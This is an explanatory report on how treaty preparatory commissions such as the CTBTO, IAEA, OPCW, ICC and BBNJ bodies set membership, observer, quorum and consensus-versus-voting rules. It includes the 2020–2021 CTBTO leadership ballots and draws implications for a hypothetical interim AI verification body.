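# Membership, voting and consensus rules in treaty preparatory commissions, and what they imply for an interim AI verification body

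## What a preparatory commission is and what its rules decide

A preparatory commission is a temporary body that states set up after they agree on a treaty but before it takes effect. Many treaties need an organisation to run them, with a budget, a staff and sometimes inspectors and laboratories. That organisation cannot legally exist until the treaty takes effect, so the commission drafts its first rules and budgets and, where the treaty provides for inspections, may begin to build and test the equipment. States have set up preparatory commissions for nuclear energy, deep seabed mining, chemical weapons, nuclear tests, the International Criminal Court and, most recently, the protection of marine life on the high seas.

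The same gap would arise after any international agreement on artificial intelligence that relied on verification, meaning checks that the parties keep to its terms. An interim AI verification body, still hypothetical, would have to develop and test those checks before the agreement took effect. Its founders would have to settle who its members are and how it makes decisions. The older commissions are the closest available evidence of how such choices turn out.

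### From adoption to entry into force

The treaty that created the International Criminal Court followed the usual sequence. According to the United Nations' *Establishment of an international criminal court* (1998), 160 states took part in a conference in Rome from 15 June to 17 July 1998, and on the last day the conference adopted the court's Statute. Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but does not bind any state. The Statute opened for signature the same day. A government that signs declares its support for the text and becomes a signatory, but it does not yet take on the treaty's main duties. Those come with ratification, the formal consent that a government often gives only after its parliament has approved. The treaty still has no legal force until enough states have ratified it. The Rome Statute required ratification by any sixty states, followed by a waiting period of about two months.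 The treaty then enters into force, which means it becomes law for the states that have ratified it, and they become states parties.

The wait for entry into force varies widely. According to the United Nations, the high seas biodiversity agreement (usually called BBNJ, for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction") was adopted in June 2023 and entered into force two and a half years later, on 17 January 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention took a little over four years from signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996 and has still not entered into force.

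States fill the gap because some treaties have to work from their first day. The signatories of the test ban decided that they needed an interim organisation because the planned activities were so extensive and had to be fully operational at entry into force, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. (CTBTO stands for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. The organisation itself does not exist yet, and its preparatory commission uses the initials.)

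How much a commission can do in the meantime depends on its founding text. The Rome conference gave the International Criminal Court's commission several documents to draft, including the rules of procedure and evidence, a first budget and a definition of aggression, and left secretariat services to the United Nations. The commission met ten times in New York. The United Nations' *A guide to the report of the Preparatory Commission* (2002) shows that it finished the two texts that had a deadline on the day they were due, 30 June 2000. It did not agree on a definition of aggression, which had no deadline, and passed on a discussion paper instead.

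The test ban's signatories gave their preparatory commission much broader powers. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) gives the commission the standing of an international organisation. The commission can sign agreements with governments, appoint an Executive Secretary, run a provisional secretariat and operate monitoring equipment.

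Under the 1982 resolutions in the United Nations' *List of Documents*, the seabed commission could register "pioneer investors", states or companies that had spent at least 30 million dollars on seabed exploration and related work. A registered investor gained the exclusive right to explore an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres. A state had to sign the Law of the Sea Convention before it could apply or sponsor a company, so the commission could offer signatories something of commercial value years before the convention entered into force.

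Under their founding texts, the test ban, seabed, court and BBNJ commissions each end with the first meeting of the treaty's parties rather than on a fixed date. A commission therefore has little time to prepare if ratifications come quickly, and continues indefinitely if the treaty never gets enough of them.

### Preparatory committees

Diplomats use "PrepCom" for preparatory commissions and also for preparatory committees, which do a different job. A preparatory committee prepares for a conference. The one that met in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026 is preparing for negotiations, due to begin in 2028, on a treaty on crimes against humanity. There is no adopted treaty yet, so there are no signatories and no organisation to build. The International Criminal Court had both kinds of body. In 1995 the United Nations General Assembly created a committee to work towards a draft text for the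 Rome conference, and in 1998 the conference created a commission to prepare for the court.

States spent much of the January meeting on procedure. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) describes how Russia challenged the election of the chair within five minutes of the opening. States then disputed the size of the bureau, the group of officers who steer the meetings, until 21 January, when they accepted the chair's proposal of two members from each regional group. The Eastern European states had three competing candidates, from Russia, Slovenia and Ukraine. The committee chose among them by secret ballot on 27 January, its only vote, and the Russian candidate received 74 of the 83 votes needed. These disputes mattered because the same bureau will preside in April 2027, when the committee is due to adopt the rules for the negotiating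 conference, including how it decides if consensus fails.

### The commissions compared

Three terms recur in every founding text or in the practice around it. Consensus means that a body adopts a decision without a vote because no member formally objects, even if some members disagree with it. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus the resolution that created the crimes against humanity committee. Russia had opposed the resolution but only dissociated itself from the text, as Just Security reports. A single formal objection prevents consensus. Some rules then allow a fallback vote, which commonly requires a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting", a phrase that leaves abstentions out of the count.

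An observer may attend and usually speak but cannot take part in decisions. In the seabed commission, states that had signed only the Final Act (the conference's closing record) could participate fully in the deliberations as observers.

An assessed contribution is the share of the budget that a member has to pay. The test ban commission sets these shares using the scale that the United Nations uses for its own members, adjusted for the difference in membership. Members may add voluntary contributions in money or equipment. The seabed commission drew its expenses from the regular budget of the United Nations instead of billing its members.

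The table lists six commissions by their founding texts. The signatories of the chemical weapons convention created its commission through the Paris Resolution, which they adopted at the signing ceremony in January 1993 (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 2015). The commission worked until the convention entered into force in 1997 (OPCW, *Preparatory Commission*). An annex to the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) established that agency's commission. For BBNJ, the General Assembly passed a resolution in April 2024, which the United Nations summarises on its page about the commission.

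| Treaty | Founding text | Years | Who could be a member | Decision rule in the founding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Annex I to the Statute, 1956 | 1956–1957 | 18 states: 12 named in the annex, 6 chosen by the conference on the Statute | None; the commission adopts its own rules |
| Law of the Sea Convention (seabed) | Resolution I, 1982, in the United Nations conference record | 1983–1994 | States that had signed or acceded, and Namibia through its United Nations council | None for ordinary decisions; the conference's rules govern the adoption of the commission's own |
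| Chemical Weapons Convention | Paris Resolution, 1993, in the OPCW legal texts | 1993–1997 | All signatories | Consensus; failing that, two thirds of members present and voting on matters of substance |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | CTBTO resolution, 1996 | 1996 to the present | All signatories | Consensus; after a 24-hour pause, two thirds of members present and voting on matters of substance |
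| Rome Statute (International Criminal Court) | Resolution F, 1998, in the United Nations note | 1999–2002 | States that had signed the Final Act, and others invited to the conference | None; the commission adopts its own rules |
| BBNJ Agreement | General Assembly resolution 78/272, summarised by the United Nations | 2024 onwards | All United Nations members, members of its specialised agencies and parties to the Law of the Sea Convention | Every effort in good faith at consensus, a rule taken over from the negotiating conference |

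The rules in the membership column range from a closed list of states to open participation. In the seabed, chemical weapons and test ban commissions, a state had to sign or join the treaty to become a member. The court and BBNJ commissions required neither, so a state could help write the rules of an institution it might never join.

As the last column shows, three of the six founding texts contain no rule for ordinary decisions, so each of those commissions had to agree on how it would decide before it could safely decide anything contentious. The seabed resolution did supply a procedure for reaching that agreement, borrowed from a conference that had pledged not to vote on matters of substance until it had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

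### The nuclear test ban and its 44 states

The test ban commission is the closest precedent for a body that would prepare AI verification, because it has built a working verification system for a treaty that is not in force. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its verification system has three parts.

The International Monitoring System is a sensor network that will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations were in place and certified at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Seismic stations detect tremors in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. All three help to locate an explosion. Radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases, which can show whether the explosion was nuclear.

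The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes them for the secretariat and the signatories. Mayhew and Höfter write in *Navigating the CTBTO* that the data also help detect earthquakes and tsunamis, which benefits members whether or not anyone tests a nuclear weapon.

The third part, on-site inspections, depends most on the treaty. Once it is in force, a party will be able to request an inspection of a place where it suspects a nuclear explosion. Until then the commission can only write procedures, train people and hold exercises. Namibia agreed to host the next full field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

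This is a large undertaking for a temporary body. At the end of 2025 the commission had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts. Its budget for that year was about 139 million dollars at its own exchange rate, and it spends about 80 per cent of its budget on verification.

The commission has lasted 30 years because the treaty enters into force only 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list ensures that the ban cannot begin without the countries most able to break it, but it also lets each of them hold up the treaty for everyone else.

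Nine of the listed states have no ratification in force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Altogether 187 states have signed, but further ratifications by states outside the list do not bring the treaty closer to entering into force. Since 1999 the ratifying states have met every two years to look for ways to speed up the process, and the 14th conference, in 2025, called for further action. The commission continues because the meeting that would dissolve it cannot take place.

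A state becomes a member by signing the treaty, even if it does not ratify, so six of the nine states whose ratification is still missing sit in the commission. If the founders had reserved seats for states that ratify, China and the United States, which have not ratified, would have had no vote on the system and much less reason to host parts of it. The one station that the commission certified in 2025 was an infrasound station in China. Membership by signature also lets a state help direct the work for decades while its own missing ratification keeps the treaty from taking effect.

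### The drafter's problem

A state whose participation is essential to the agreement's purpose is unlikely to join an interim body if other members can commit it against its will. It will want a seat before it has ratified, a decision rule that protects it from being outvoted, and perhaps a place on the list of states whose ratification the treaty needs. These protections make joining safer, but they also let the state stop the work by withholding consensus on a budget or a technical manual, or by keeping its seat and never ratifying. For an AI agreement, the essential states would be the United States and China, whose companies develop most of the leading models. A commission without these protections might run smoothly but would risk having neither country as a member. Allowing a vote when consensus fails would only partly solve the problem, because the body depends on its members' cooperation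 before the treaty enters into force. Two thirds of the members could approve a method for inspecting computing facilities over the objection of the country where the facilities are located, but the inspectors would still need that country's permission to test the method there.

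## Who may take part: members, observers and states left outside

Drafters decide membership first, because the members will adopt most of the rules that follow. The six commissions' rules set different conditions for membership. They also differ in how far a government can influence the new organisation without ever accepting the treaty.

### Signatories only

Under CTBTO's *Rules of Procedure of the Preparatory Commission* (2010), every state that has signed the treaty is a member of the test ban commission. Before the test ban, negotiators in Geneva had used nearly the same words for the chemical weapons commission, in a founding text that they attached to the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992).

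Signing the test ban treaty gives a state one vote in its preparatory commission and the right to send experts to any of the commission's subsidiary bodies, including the technical ones. It also makes the state's citizens eligible for posts in the provisional secretariat, which both founding texts reserve for nationals of signatories. Drafters of an AI agreement should be cautious about copying that clause. If the United States or China stayed out, the secretariat could not hire that country's citizens and would lose access to much of the world's expertise on the systems it was supposed to check.

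In return a signatory takes on a bill and a legal duty. Members pay according to the United Nations scale, but the two texts differ on who counts as a payer. The 1992 draft divided the costs among signatories "participating in the Commission". The founding resolution of the CTBTO commission divides them among all signatories, so a government cannot sign and then save money by staying at home. (A member that falls a year behind can lose its vote.)

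Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

The duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention is much weaker than a duty to comply. A signatory of an AI agreement would not have to admit inspectors or respect a limit on training new models. It would have to avoid steps that made the agreement pointless by the time it took effect, and governments would probably disagree about which steps those were. A signatory can also end the duty by announcing that it will not ratify. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts much of the text as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice. Article 18 therefore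 commits a state to little in return for a seat, and drafters should not count on it to restrain a government that changes its mind.

Requiring only a signature for membership helps a commission start quickly. Under the 1992 draft of the chemical weapons convention, the commission had to meet within 30 days of the fiftieth signature, while the test ban text allowed 60 days. The chemical weapons convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and Stock, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, dates the commission's first session to 8 February.

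A membership this broad includes states that signed and then lost interest. Their absence can leave a meeting without a quorum, the number of members that must be present before it can do business. The test ban commission requires a majority of all its members, including absent ones, which with 187 signatories means 94 delegations. A body for AI verification might have dozens of members with no large computing facilities and little reason to attend, so its drafter would do better to set the quorum at a lower fraction of the membership.

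### Every state invited to the conference

The International Criminal Court's preparatory commission had a looser membership requirement. Under Resolution F, its members were the states that had signed the Final Act of the Rome conference and "other States which have been invited to participate". The Statute and the Final Act opened for signature on the same day as separate texts (United Nations, 1998). A government that signs only the Final Act has not endorsed the treaty, and Article 18 does not bind it.

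Under the second half of the formula, a state that was invited and then refused to sign anything could still sit in the commission as a full member. It also owed no separate contribution, because the United Nations provided the secretariat.

This rule suited a conference that had ended with disputes unresolved. At the closing session, several delegations deplored the absence of nuclear weapons from the Statute's list of serious violations. If only signatories had been admitted, governments with such doubts would have had to resolve them before the commission's first meeting or miss the drafting. Under Resolution F, they could take part in the drafting while they decided whether to sign.

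The United States, which has never ratified the Statute, helped the commission draft the definitions of the crimes and the procedure for trials. But under Resolution F, the commission could only prepare proposals. Its report went to the Assembly of States Parties, where only states that had ratified could vote. A state outside the treaty could therefore shape the wording that the parties received but could not stop them from changing it.

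### Eighteen chosen states

The founders of the IAEA instead chose the members of its preparatory commission themselves. The annex to the Statute names twelve: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The conference that adopted the Statute chose six more. The annex took effect on 26 October 1956, the first day states could sign, so the commission existed before any state had ratified.

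Getting onto the list was difficult, but a listed state had to give very little. The annex does not make signature a condition of membership, and it sets no compulsory contributions. The commission could borrow from the United Nations, and the new agency would repay the loan. If the loan was not enough, governments could advance money and deduct it from what they would later owe.

The commission's eighteen members, which included no Chinese government, had considerable power. They prepared the first year's programme and budget, made recommendations on the agency's permanent headquarters, negotiated a draft agreement with the United Nations and designated members of the first Board of Governors, the agency's smaller governing body. A state outside the commission could sign and ratify the Statute, but it had no vote on any of this until the General Conference met.

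An IAEA record of the commission's 61st meeting lists 17 of the 18 delegations as present, with the Brazilian delegate presiding. All twelve named states attended, together with Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan and Pakistan. A commission of this size can meet dozens of times within about a year, which a commission with 187 members could hardly do.

The IAEA Statute needed 18 ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five were members of the preparatory commission, but none could alone block the agency from being set up. The United Nations Treaty Collection shows that the Soviet Union ratified on 8 April 1957 and the other four on 29 July. The Statute entered into force that day, nine months after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, cannot enter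 into force until all 44 of its listed states ratify it.

For an AI agreement, a list of named members can include the United States and China from the first day, without waiting for either to sign. The IAEA case shows that rivals can share such a body during a period of hostility. It is weaker evidence that a seat makes a government more willing to ratify, because the five had already agreed on the Statute when the commission began. Nobody can be sure which countries will have the largest computing facilities in ten years, so a list should come with a way to add states.

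### Open to all, with a deadline

The BBNJ commission looks like the most open of the six. Singapore's draft of the commission's founding resolution, United Nations (2024), admitted states whether or not they had signed the new agreement, and the General Assembly kept this rule.

Two further paragraphs narrow it considerably. After 20 September 2025, or after entry into force if that came sooner, only states that had signed or joined the agreement could take part in decisions. The same rule applied to the European Union, as an organisation of states. The commission also had to wait until its final meeting, in 2026, to decide what to recommend to the treaty's first conference of parties. Every government could therefore negotiate during 2025, but only signatories and parties could adopt the results. The agreement also closed for signature after 20 September 2025, so a state that had not signed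 by then would have to complete ratification or accession to gain a say.

The commission held three working sessions after a short meeting in June 2024 to elect officers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) describes a compromise at that first meeting, in which nine states from the Asia-Pacific group agreed to rotate through the region's three seats on the bureau. The sessions of April and August 2025 covered the rules for the conference of parties, the secretariat, the subsidiary bodies and funding. Several key questions were still unresolved when IDDRI (2026), a French policy institute, reviewed the work in March 2026.

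The final session ran from 23 March to 2 April 2026, after the agreement had entered into force. By then it had 145 signatures, up from 67 on the first day, and 85 ratifications, according to Le Billon and Ladefoged (2026) in *What does China’s host bid mean for the High Seas Treaty?* One hundred states and the European Union submitted formal credentials, the documents naming their delegates. More than 40 signatories therefore submitted none, though they may still have attended.

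Delegates agreed on how to start up the clearing-house, through which parties will exchange information, and on how the conference of parties should choose where to base the secretariat. UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) lists three other outcomes: a finished memorandum with the Global Environment Facility (an international fund for environmental projects), the terms of a voluntary trust fund, and a committee to design a further special fund.

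The negotiators did not finish the rules of procedure for the conference of parties, its financial rules or the terms of reference for its subsidiary bodies. All three went forward with brackets around the wording they had not agreed on. The co-chairs had warned on the opening day that there was no reason to expect these disputes to become easier at the conference itself. At the close, the Alliance of Small Island States complained that the negotiators had made less progress than was needed.

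The secretariat's location is also undecided, and the process of choosing it has shown how the right to decide changes between a commission and the conference that follows it. Belgium and Chile were the only candidates until 16 January 2026, when China proposed Xiamen. AFP's *China bids to host secretariat of new high seas treaty* (2026) described this as a surprise bid. On 6 November Belgium and Chile merged their bids. According to allAfrica's *Accord sur la «Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction»*, they would put the secretariat in Valparaíso and run the clearing-house from Brussels.

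The United States welcomed the joint offer. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States was not a party and had "no say", according to the state-run Global Times article *US has no say in BBNJ secretariat location, Chinese FM says*. The United States signed the agreement in 2023 but has not ratified it. As a signatory, it was entitled to take part in the commission's decisions in the spring of 2026, but it will have no vote when the conference of parties meets from 11 to 22 January 2027 and considers the secretariat's location.

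Drafters who admit signatories to an interim AI body should expect those signatories to lose status in the same way once a conference of parties takes over. A government that helped run the body for years may then have no say in its decisions, and it will want to know this before it signs.

### The cost of attending

Some states that are entitled to attend need financial help to do so. At the Rome conference, 33 least developed countries and 19 other developing countries relied on trust funds to take part, about a third of the 160 states present. The BBNJ commission has a similar fund. Singapore's draft resolution extended it to cover daily expenses as well as economy-class fares, but limited it to one delegate per state for each meeting. The final session had up to two meetings running at the same time, and a government whose only delegate was paid for by the fund could not attend both.

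Host countries can lower these costs, and they compete to do so. The Netherlands offered the chemical weapons commission a free office building for up to five years, a conference room for about 170 delegations and free training for 100 to 150 candidate inspectors, mainly from developing countries. China's offer for Xiamen includes a 15-storey building and three million dollars for the BBNJ trust fund. Such offers affect who has influence as well as who attends. Le Billon and Ladefoged argue that a secretariat's location helps determine which delegations can afford to come and which issues get attention.

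To take part in a technical commission, states can need expertise as much as travel money. A state with no specialists in computer hardware could attend every meeting on AI verification and still have to rely on other governments' claims about what an inspection method can detect. The training places in the Dutch offer are a better model for solving that problem than a travel fund.

### Observers

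The test ban commission grants observer status narrowly. Rule 5, as amended in June 2010, lets non-signatory states "which are to have IMS facilities" (monitoring stations) on their territory attend the commission's plenary sessions and the meetings of its subsidiary bodies. These states take no part in decisions and pay their own costs.

The condition is based on practical need, not political importance. The secretariat needs a host's permission to build and run a station, and the host has reason to follow the technical rules for equipment on its own soil. Pakistan and India are both nuclear powers that have not signed the treaty, but only Pakistan qualifies, because the treaty's station list includes sites there and none in India. This part of Rule 5 therefore does not let India attend, even though its ratification is just as necessary for entry into force. Pakistan's right to attend has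 not led it to sign, whatever use it has made of that right.

The seabed commission gave observers more rights. A state that had signed only the Final Act could participate fully in the deliberations, whereas Rule 5 gives a non-signatory a right to attend and lets the chair decide whether anyone may speak. When decisions were made by consensus, the seabed observers were close to being members, because they could argue for or against any proposal and lacked only the power to block it with a formal objection.

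Rule 5 also admits the United Nations, holders of a standing invitation to the General Assembly's sessions, and international organisations that the commission invites. The rule makes no provision for campaign groups, universities or companies, and the commission's meetings are closed unless it decides otherwise. The BBNJ resolution opens participation much more widely. In Singapore's draft, accredited non-governmental organisations could attend formal meetings, receive the official documents and have a limited number of speakers address delegates. So many observers registered for the 2026 session that the co-chairs raised meeting room capacity as a problem.

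Attending formal meetings gives observers only limited access, since delegates often settle the hardest points elsewhere. In 2026 one of those points was how to admit observers to the conference of parties. Many delegations wanted to admit campaign groups and other non-state observers only if no party objected. Others protested that a single government could then shut out a critic. Singapore brought back a compromise from informal talks, under which the parties would first look for objections and the conference would then decide the matter as a question of procedure.

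An AI body would have to decide whether companies may take part, since they own most of the chips and models it would want to examine. Neither the test ban rules nor the BBNJ rules give companies a place of their own. The test ban rules let each member's representative bring advisers, so a government could put engineers from its own industry on its delegation. This favours countries with large AI companies. To draw on the companies' knowledge without strengthening those delegations, drafters could let the secretariat call technical witnesses, who would answer questions and leave before members negotiated.

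### What open membership achieves

Supporters of open membership argue that reluctant states become more likely to join a treaty when they help to prepare it. Critics reply that such states shape the rules and then never accept them. The commissions offer some evidence on both points, but no two differ only in their membership rules, so the effect of those rules is hard to isolate.

There is little evidence that opening a commission to outside states leads them to take part or to join the treaty. Russia had still not signed the BBNJ agreement after two years of access to its commission. At the last plenary session, in April 2026, it said that the documents were imbalanced and that it would have dissociated itself from the consensus if it had been taking part in decisions. The United States stayed away from the seabed commission altogether. Another 78 states signed the BBNJ agreement after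 its first day, but governments had many reasons to sign a popular environmental treaty, and nobody can say how many did so to keep their say in the commission.

Benefits reserved for members look more promising than access alone. The seabed commission granted mining registrations only to signatories and the companies they sponsored. A government that had spent more than a year in the BBNJ talks would lose its part in the decisions if it did not sign by the deadline. Both rules gave outsiders something to lose by waiting. An AI body might offer its members access to test results or jointly developed verification tools, provided that a key state could not easily produce them itself.

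The critics have a clearer example in the BBNJ talks, where delegates argued for days over marine protected areas in waters that a state claims as its own. Under the resulting draft rule, a state may notify the secretariat that a proposal raises this concern, and the conference of parties may then consider the proposal but not decide on it. As Earth Negotiations Bulletin summarises it, the draft gives this right to "a State" and not to "a Party", so a government that never joins the agreement could stop its members from protecting an area. El Salvador had argued openly that non-parties should be able to object.

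This is not certain to happen. Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Egypt, India, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia all reserved their positions on the rule, and the Philippines insisted that it created no veto. The parties can still rewrite the rule in January 2027. But they have already lost time over it, because they must now reopen at their first conference an argument that the commission was supposed to finish.

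Six of the states blocking the test ban treaty's entry into force are members of its commission, so restricting membership to signatories would not have removed the problem. But a signature requirement does make such states contribute to the costs and accept the weak duty in Article 18. The court and BBNJ commissions required neither of non-signatories.

An outsider's influence matters more when a commission's work is hard to undo. The court and BBNJ commissions mostly wrote drafts, which the parties can amend. The test ban commission signs contracts, hires staff and builds stations, and a later conference cannot easily undo thirty years of such choices. An interim AI verification body would be more like the test ban commission, because it would have to choose test sites, equipment and staff in its first year. It therefore could not copy the BBNJ commission and postpone its decisions until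 the reluctant states had signed or left.

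## How decisions are taken: consensus and the vote behind it

Once drafters know who the members will be, they have to decide how many must agree for a decision to stand. In the chemical weapons and test ban commissions, members had to seek consensus first and could vote if that failed. Some other international bodies allow no vote, so a single objection can block a proposal. Although these rules differ greatly, the test ban commission votes so rarely that in most years it looks like a body that cannot vote.

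### From objection to vote

The founding resolution of the CTBTO commission sets out the procedure, and Rule 26 of CTBTO's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) repeats it almost word for word. All decisions "should be taken by consensus". If one delegation objects to a proposal and the sponsors refuse to drop it, the chair rules on whether the issue comes up for a vote. If it does, the chair must defer the vote for 24 hours, seek an agreement, and report to the members before the period ends. Delegations can use the delay to ask their capitals for new instructions.

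If someone still objects after 24 hours, the commission votes. Questions of procedure require a simple majority, and matters of substance require two-thirds. Abstentions reduce the number of yes votes a proposal needs.

If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, the commission treats it as a matter of substance unless two thirds of those voting decide otherwise. A minority large enough to defeat a proposal can therefore also stop the majority from reclassifying it as procedural.

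The 24-hour delay does not apply to points of order or to motions to adjourn or close a debate. Without that exception, a delegation could delay the meeting by a day each time it asked for an adjournment. A delegation that thinks the chair has misapplied the rules can raise a point of order and appeal against the chair's ruling, which a simple majority can overturn immediately.

The chemical weapons commission worked under the same basic rule. Neither founding text gives extra weight to the states that pay the most or have the most to inspect.

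A government that joins because of the voting rule will want to know who can change it. The test ban commission can amend its rules of procedure as it decides other matters of substance, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The voting rule has some extra protection because it is also in the founding resolution, which the signatories adopted at a separate meeting. Drafters of an AI body could likewise put in its founding resolution any rule that the United States or China regarded as a condition of joining.

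Consensus leaves room for open disagreement. In November 2025 the commission considered a recommendation to reappoint two directors of its secretariat, one of them from Russia. In its *EU Statement on the occasion of the Sixty-Fifth Session* (2025), the European Union expressed "strong disappointment" at the recommendation because of the invasion of Ukraine, then promised to help the meeting end successfully. The rules allow members to explain their position when the commission decides without a vote, and a government can satisfy its public by doing so without stopping the decision.

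### How many states it takes

The test ban commission has 187 members, and 94 of them make a quorum. If exactly 94 vote yes or no, 63 can pass a matter of substance and 32 can block it. If all 187 do, 125 votes are needed to pass it and 63 to block it.

The United States and China have one vote each, the same as Nauru. To vote down a proposal, either would need 31 other states to join it at a meeting with a bare quorum, or 62 if every member voted. The European Union is better placed, since its November 2025 statement was on behalf of 27 member states and another 11 countries aligned themselves with it. Those 38 votes could block a decision at a thinly attended meeting, but not at a full one.

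Abstentions can greatly reduce the number of yes votes needed to pass a decision. All members present count toward the quorum, but the two-thirds majority is calculated only from those voting yes or no. If 94 delegations attended and 40 of them abstained, 36 yes votes would be enough to approve an inspection manual or a budget. Drafters can guard against this by also requiring a minimum number of yes votes, but abstaining then has much the same effect as voting no.

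Under a two-thirds rule, a government can block a decision more easily in a smaller body, even though the proportion of votes required is the same. In a commission of 18 members like the IAEA's, a matter of substance would need 12 votes to pass if everyone voted, and 7 votes could block it. A government can find six allies much more easily than the 62 it would need in the larger commission. The United States and China might each accept a two-thirds rule in a small commission of states they had helped to choose, but refuse it in a commission open to every signatory.

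### Why members rarely vote

PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) reports that in October 2020 members took a controversial decision by a two-thirds majority for the first time in the commission's 24 years. The working groups, which prepare most of what the plenary adopts, also aim for consensus, according to Mayhew and Höfter.

The most likely explanation is that the commission depends on its members for money, and a state outvoted on an important matter can pay late. It would lose its voting rights after a year in arrears, but that is a weak threat to a government that expects to be outvoted anyway.

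A state can also refuse the use of its territory. The treaty assigns five monitoring stations to Iran. Those already built stopped operating between 2002 and 2006, according to a paper by Abdelkhayer, Alhowaidi and colleagues for the commission's youth group. The reasons are unclear, although Iran's national security council worried that Western governments might use the stations to obtain military data. A majority vote in Vienna could not have restarted them.

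A signatory can also leave. In 2020, PassBlue mentioned leaked discussions in the Trump administration about withdrawing the American signature. An interim AI verification body would be even more vulnerable to a withdrawal, because losing either of its two essential members would defeat its purpose.

This explanation is inferred mostly from what the members control, since governments seldom say publicly why they did not call a vote. Diplomatic habit probably plays a part too. But there is some direct evidence that votes leave resentment. When the commission failed to choose a new head in December 2020, diplomats said that grievances from the October votes had affected the result (Kimball, 2021, *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader*).

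The right to call a vote may still matter when nobody uses it. A delegation that could lose a vote the next day has a reason to accept a compromise now, whereas under strict consensus it can wait. It is hard to tell how often this has happened in the test ban commission, because its meetings are normally closed.

### The votes of 2020 and 2021

The commission's most serious voting dispute concerned the choice of its Executive Secretary, who runs the secretariat. Rule 27 makes the appointment a matter of substance, with its own voting procedure. If members cannot reach consensus, they hold a secret ballot in which each chooses one candidate. The candidate with the most votes then faces a second secret ballot, yes or no, and needs two thirds of the votes cast. If that candidate falls short, members may vote on the runner-up in the same way.

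Earlier appointments had gone more smoothly. Rauf (2021) recalls in *Stop Muddying the Waters* that in 2013 Alfredo Labbé of Chile withdrew when he fell behind, and the members appointed Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso by acclamation. In 2020 Zerbo made himself available for a third term, and Australia nominated Robert Floyd, who headed its nuclear safeguards office. The treaty limits the head of the future organisation to two four-year terms, but the commission's founding resolution and rules set no limit for the interim post, an omission Rauf attributes to sloppy drafting.

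Before members could vote on the candidates, they had to settle which of them were eligible. In July 2020, more than 70 states were behind with their payments, partly because of the pandemic. The commission may restore a member's vote if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. Kimball (2020), in *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision*, reports that 29 states applied for this exception, while PassBlue counted 25. After weeks of consultations, the commission voted on three lists. Kimball dates the vote to 12 October, and PassBlue dates it a week later.

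The African Group wanted to restore the vote to all 29 applicants. Russia proposed 15, including Iran, and Canada proposed nine. The table gives the results and the final ballots on the two candidates.

| Ballot | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020, African Group's list | 35 | 42 | 12 | 52 | Failed |
| October 2020, Russia's list | 43 | 42 | 14 | 57 | Failed |
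| October 2020, Canada's list | 52 | 20 | 16 | 48 | Carried |
| December 2020, Zerbo | 57 | 78 | 6 | 90 | Failed |
| December 2020, Floyd | 91 | 46 | 3 | 92 | Failed |
| May 2021, Floyd | 96 | 48 | 2 | 96 | Carried |

Russia's list won 43 votes to 42, enough for a simple majority, but it failed because the rules required two-thirds. The United States strongly opposed the list, apparently because of Iran, and the rule protected its position only because other states shared it. France, Germany and several other European countries voted for the list, so the vote did not split along the usual blocs.

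Canada's list shows that fewer than a third of a commission's members can decide a question. The commission had 184 members at the time, and 52 of them decided this one. If abstentions had counted towards the total, the proposal would have needed 59 votes and failed.

In December Floyd received 91 votes, one short of the 92 he needed. If one opponent had abstained instead of voting no, 91 would have been enough. Rauf reports that the number needed had risen from 91 to 92 because one state paid off arrears of a few hundred dollars on the eve of the last two rounds. If that state voted against Floyd, its payment delayed his election by five months, but the ballot was secret, so outsiders cannot know how it voted.

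The contest also gave states a reason to pay their dues. The number of members able to vote rose from 123 after the October decision to 141 by December. Rauf says that members paid dues and arrears in record amounts so that they could take part. Holding votes that members care about is therefore an advantage for a body that depends on contributions.

A new chair, Ivo Šrámek of the Czech Republic, tried again in 2021. Kimball (2021), in *Two Remain in Contention to Lead CTBTO*, reports that Šrámek held intensive informal talks to seek consensus on the process. On 26 March the members agreed by consensus on who could vote: everyone who had taken part in December, any new signatories and any states that had since paid. They also authorised Šrámek to arrange a first round by 17 May.

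The African Group, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela still challenged the chair's authority to fix the dates and asked for a special session, pointing out that all decisions should be taken by consensus. Šrámek relied on the same rule, answering that there was no consensus for a special session either, so he could not convene one. Rauf, who sided with the chair, also notes that small states without an embassy in Vienna vote by proxy and need time between rounds to send new instructions. Nauru asked for the dates to stay fixed for that reason.

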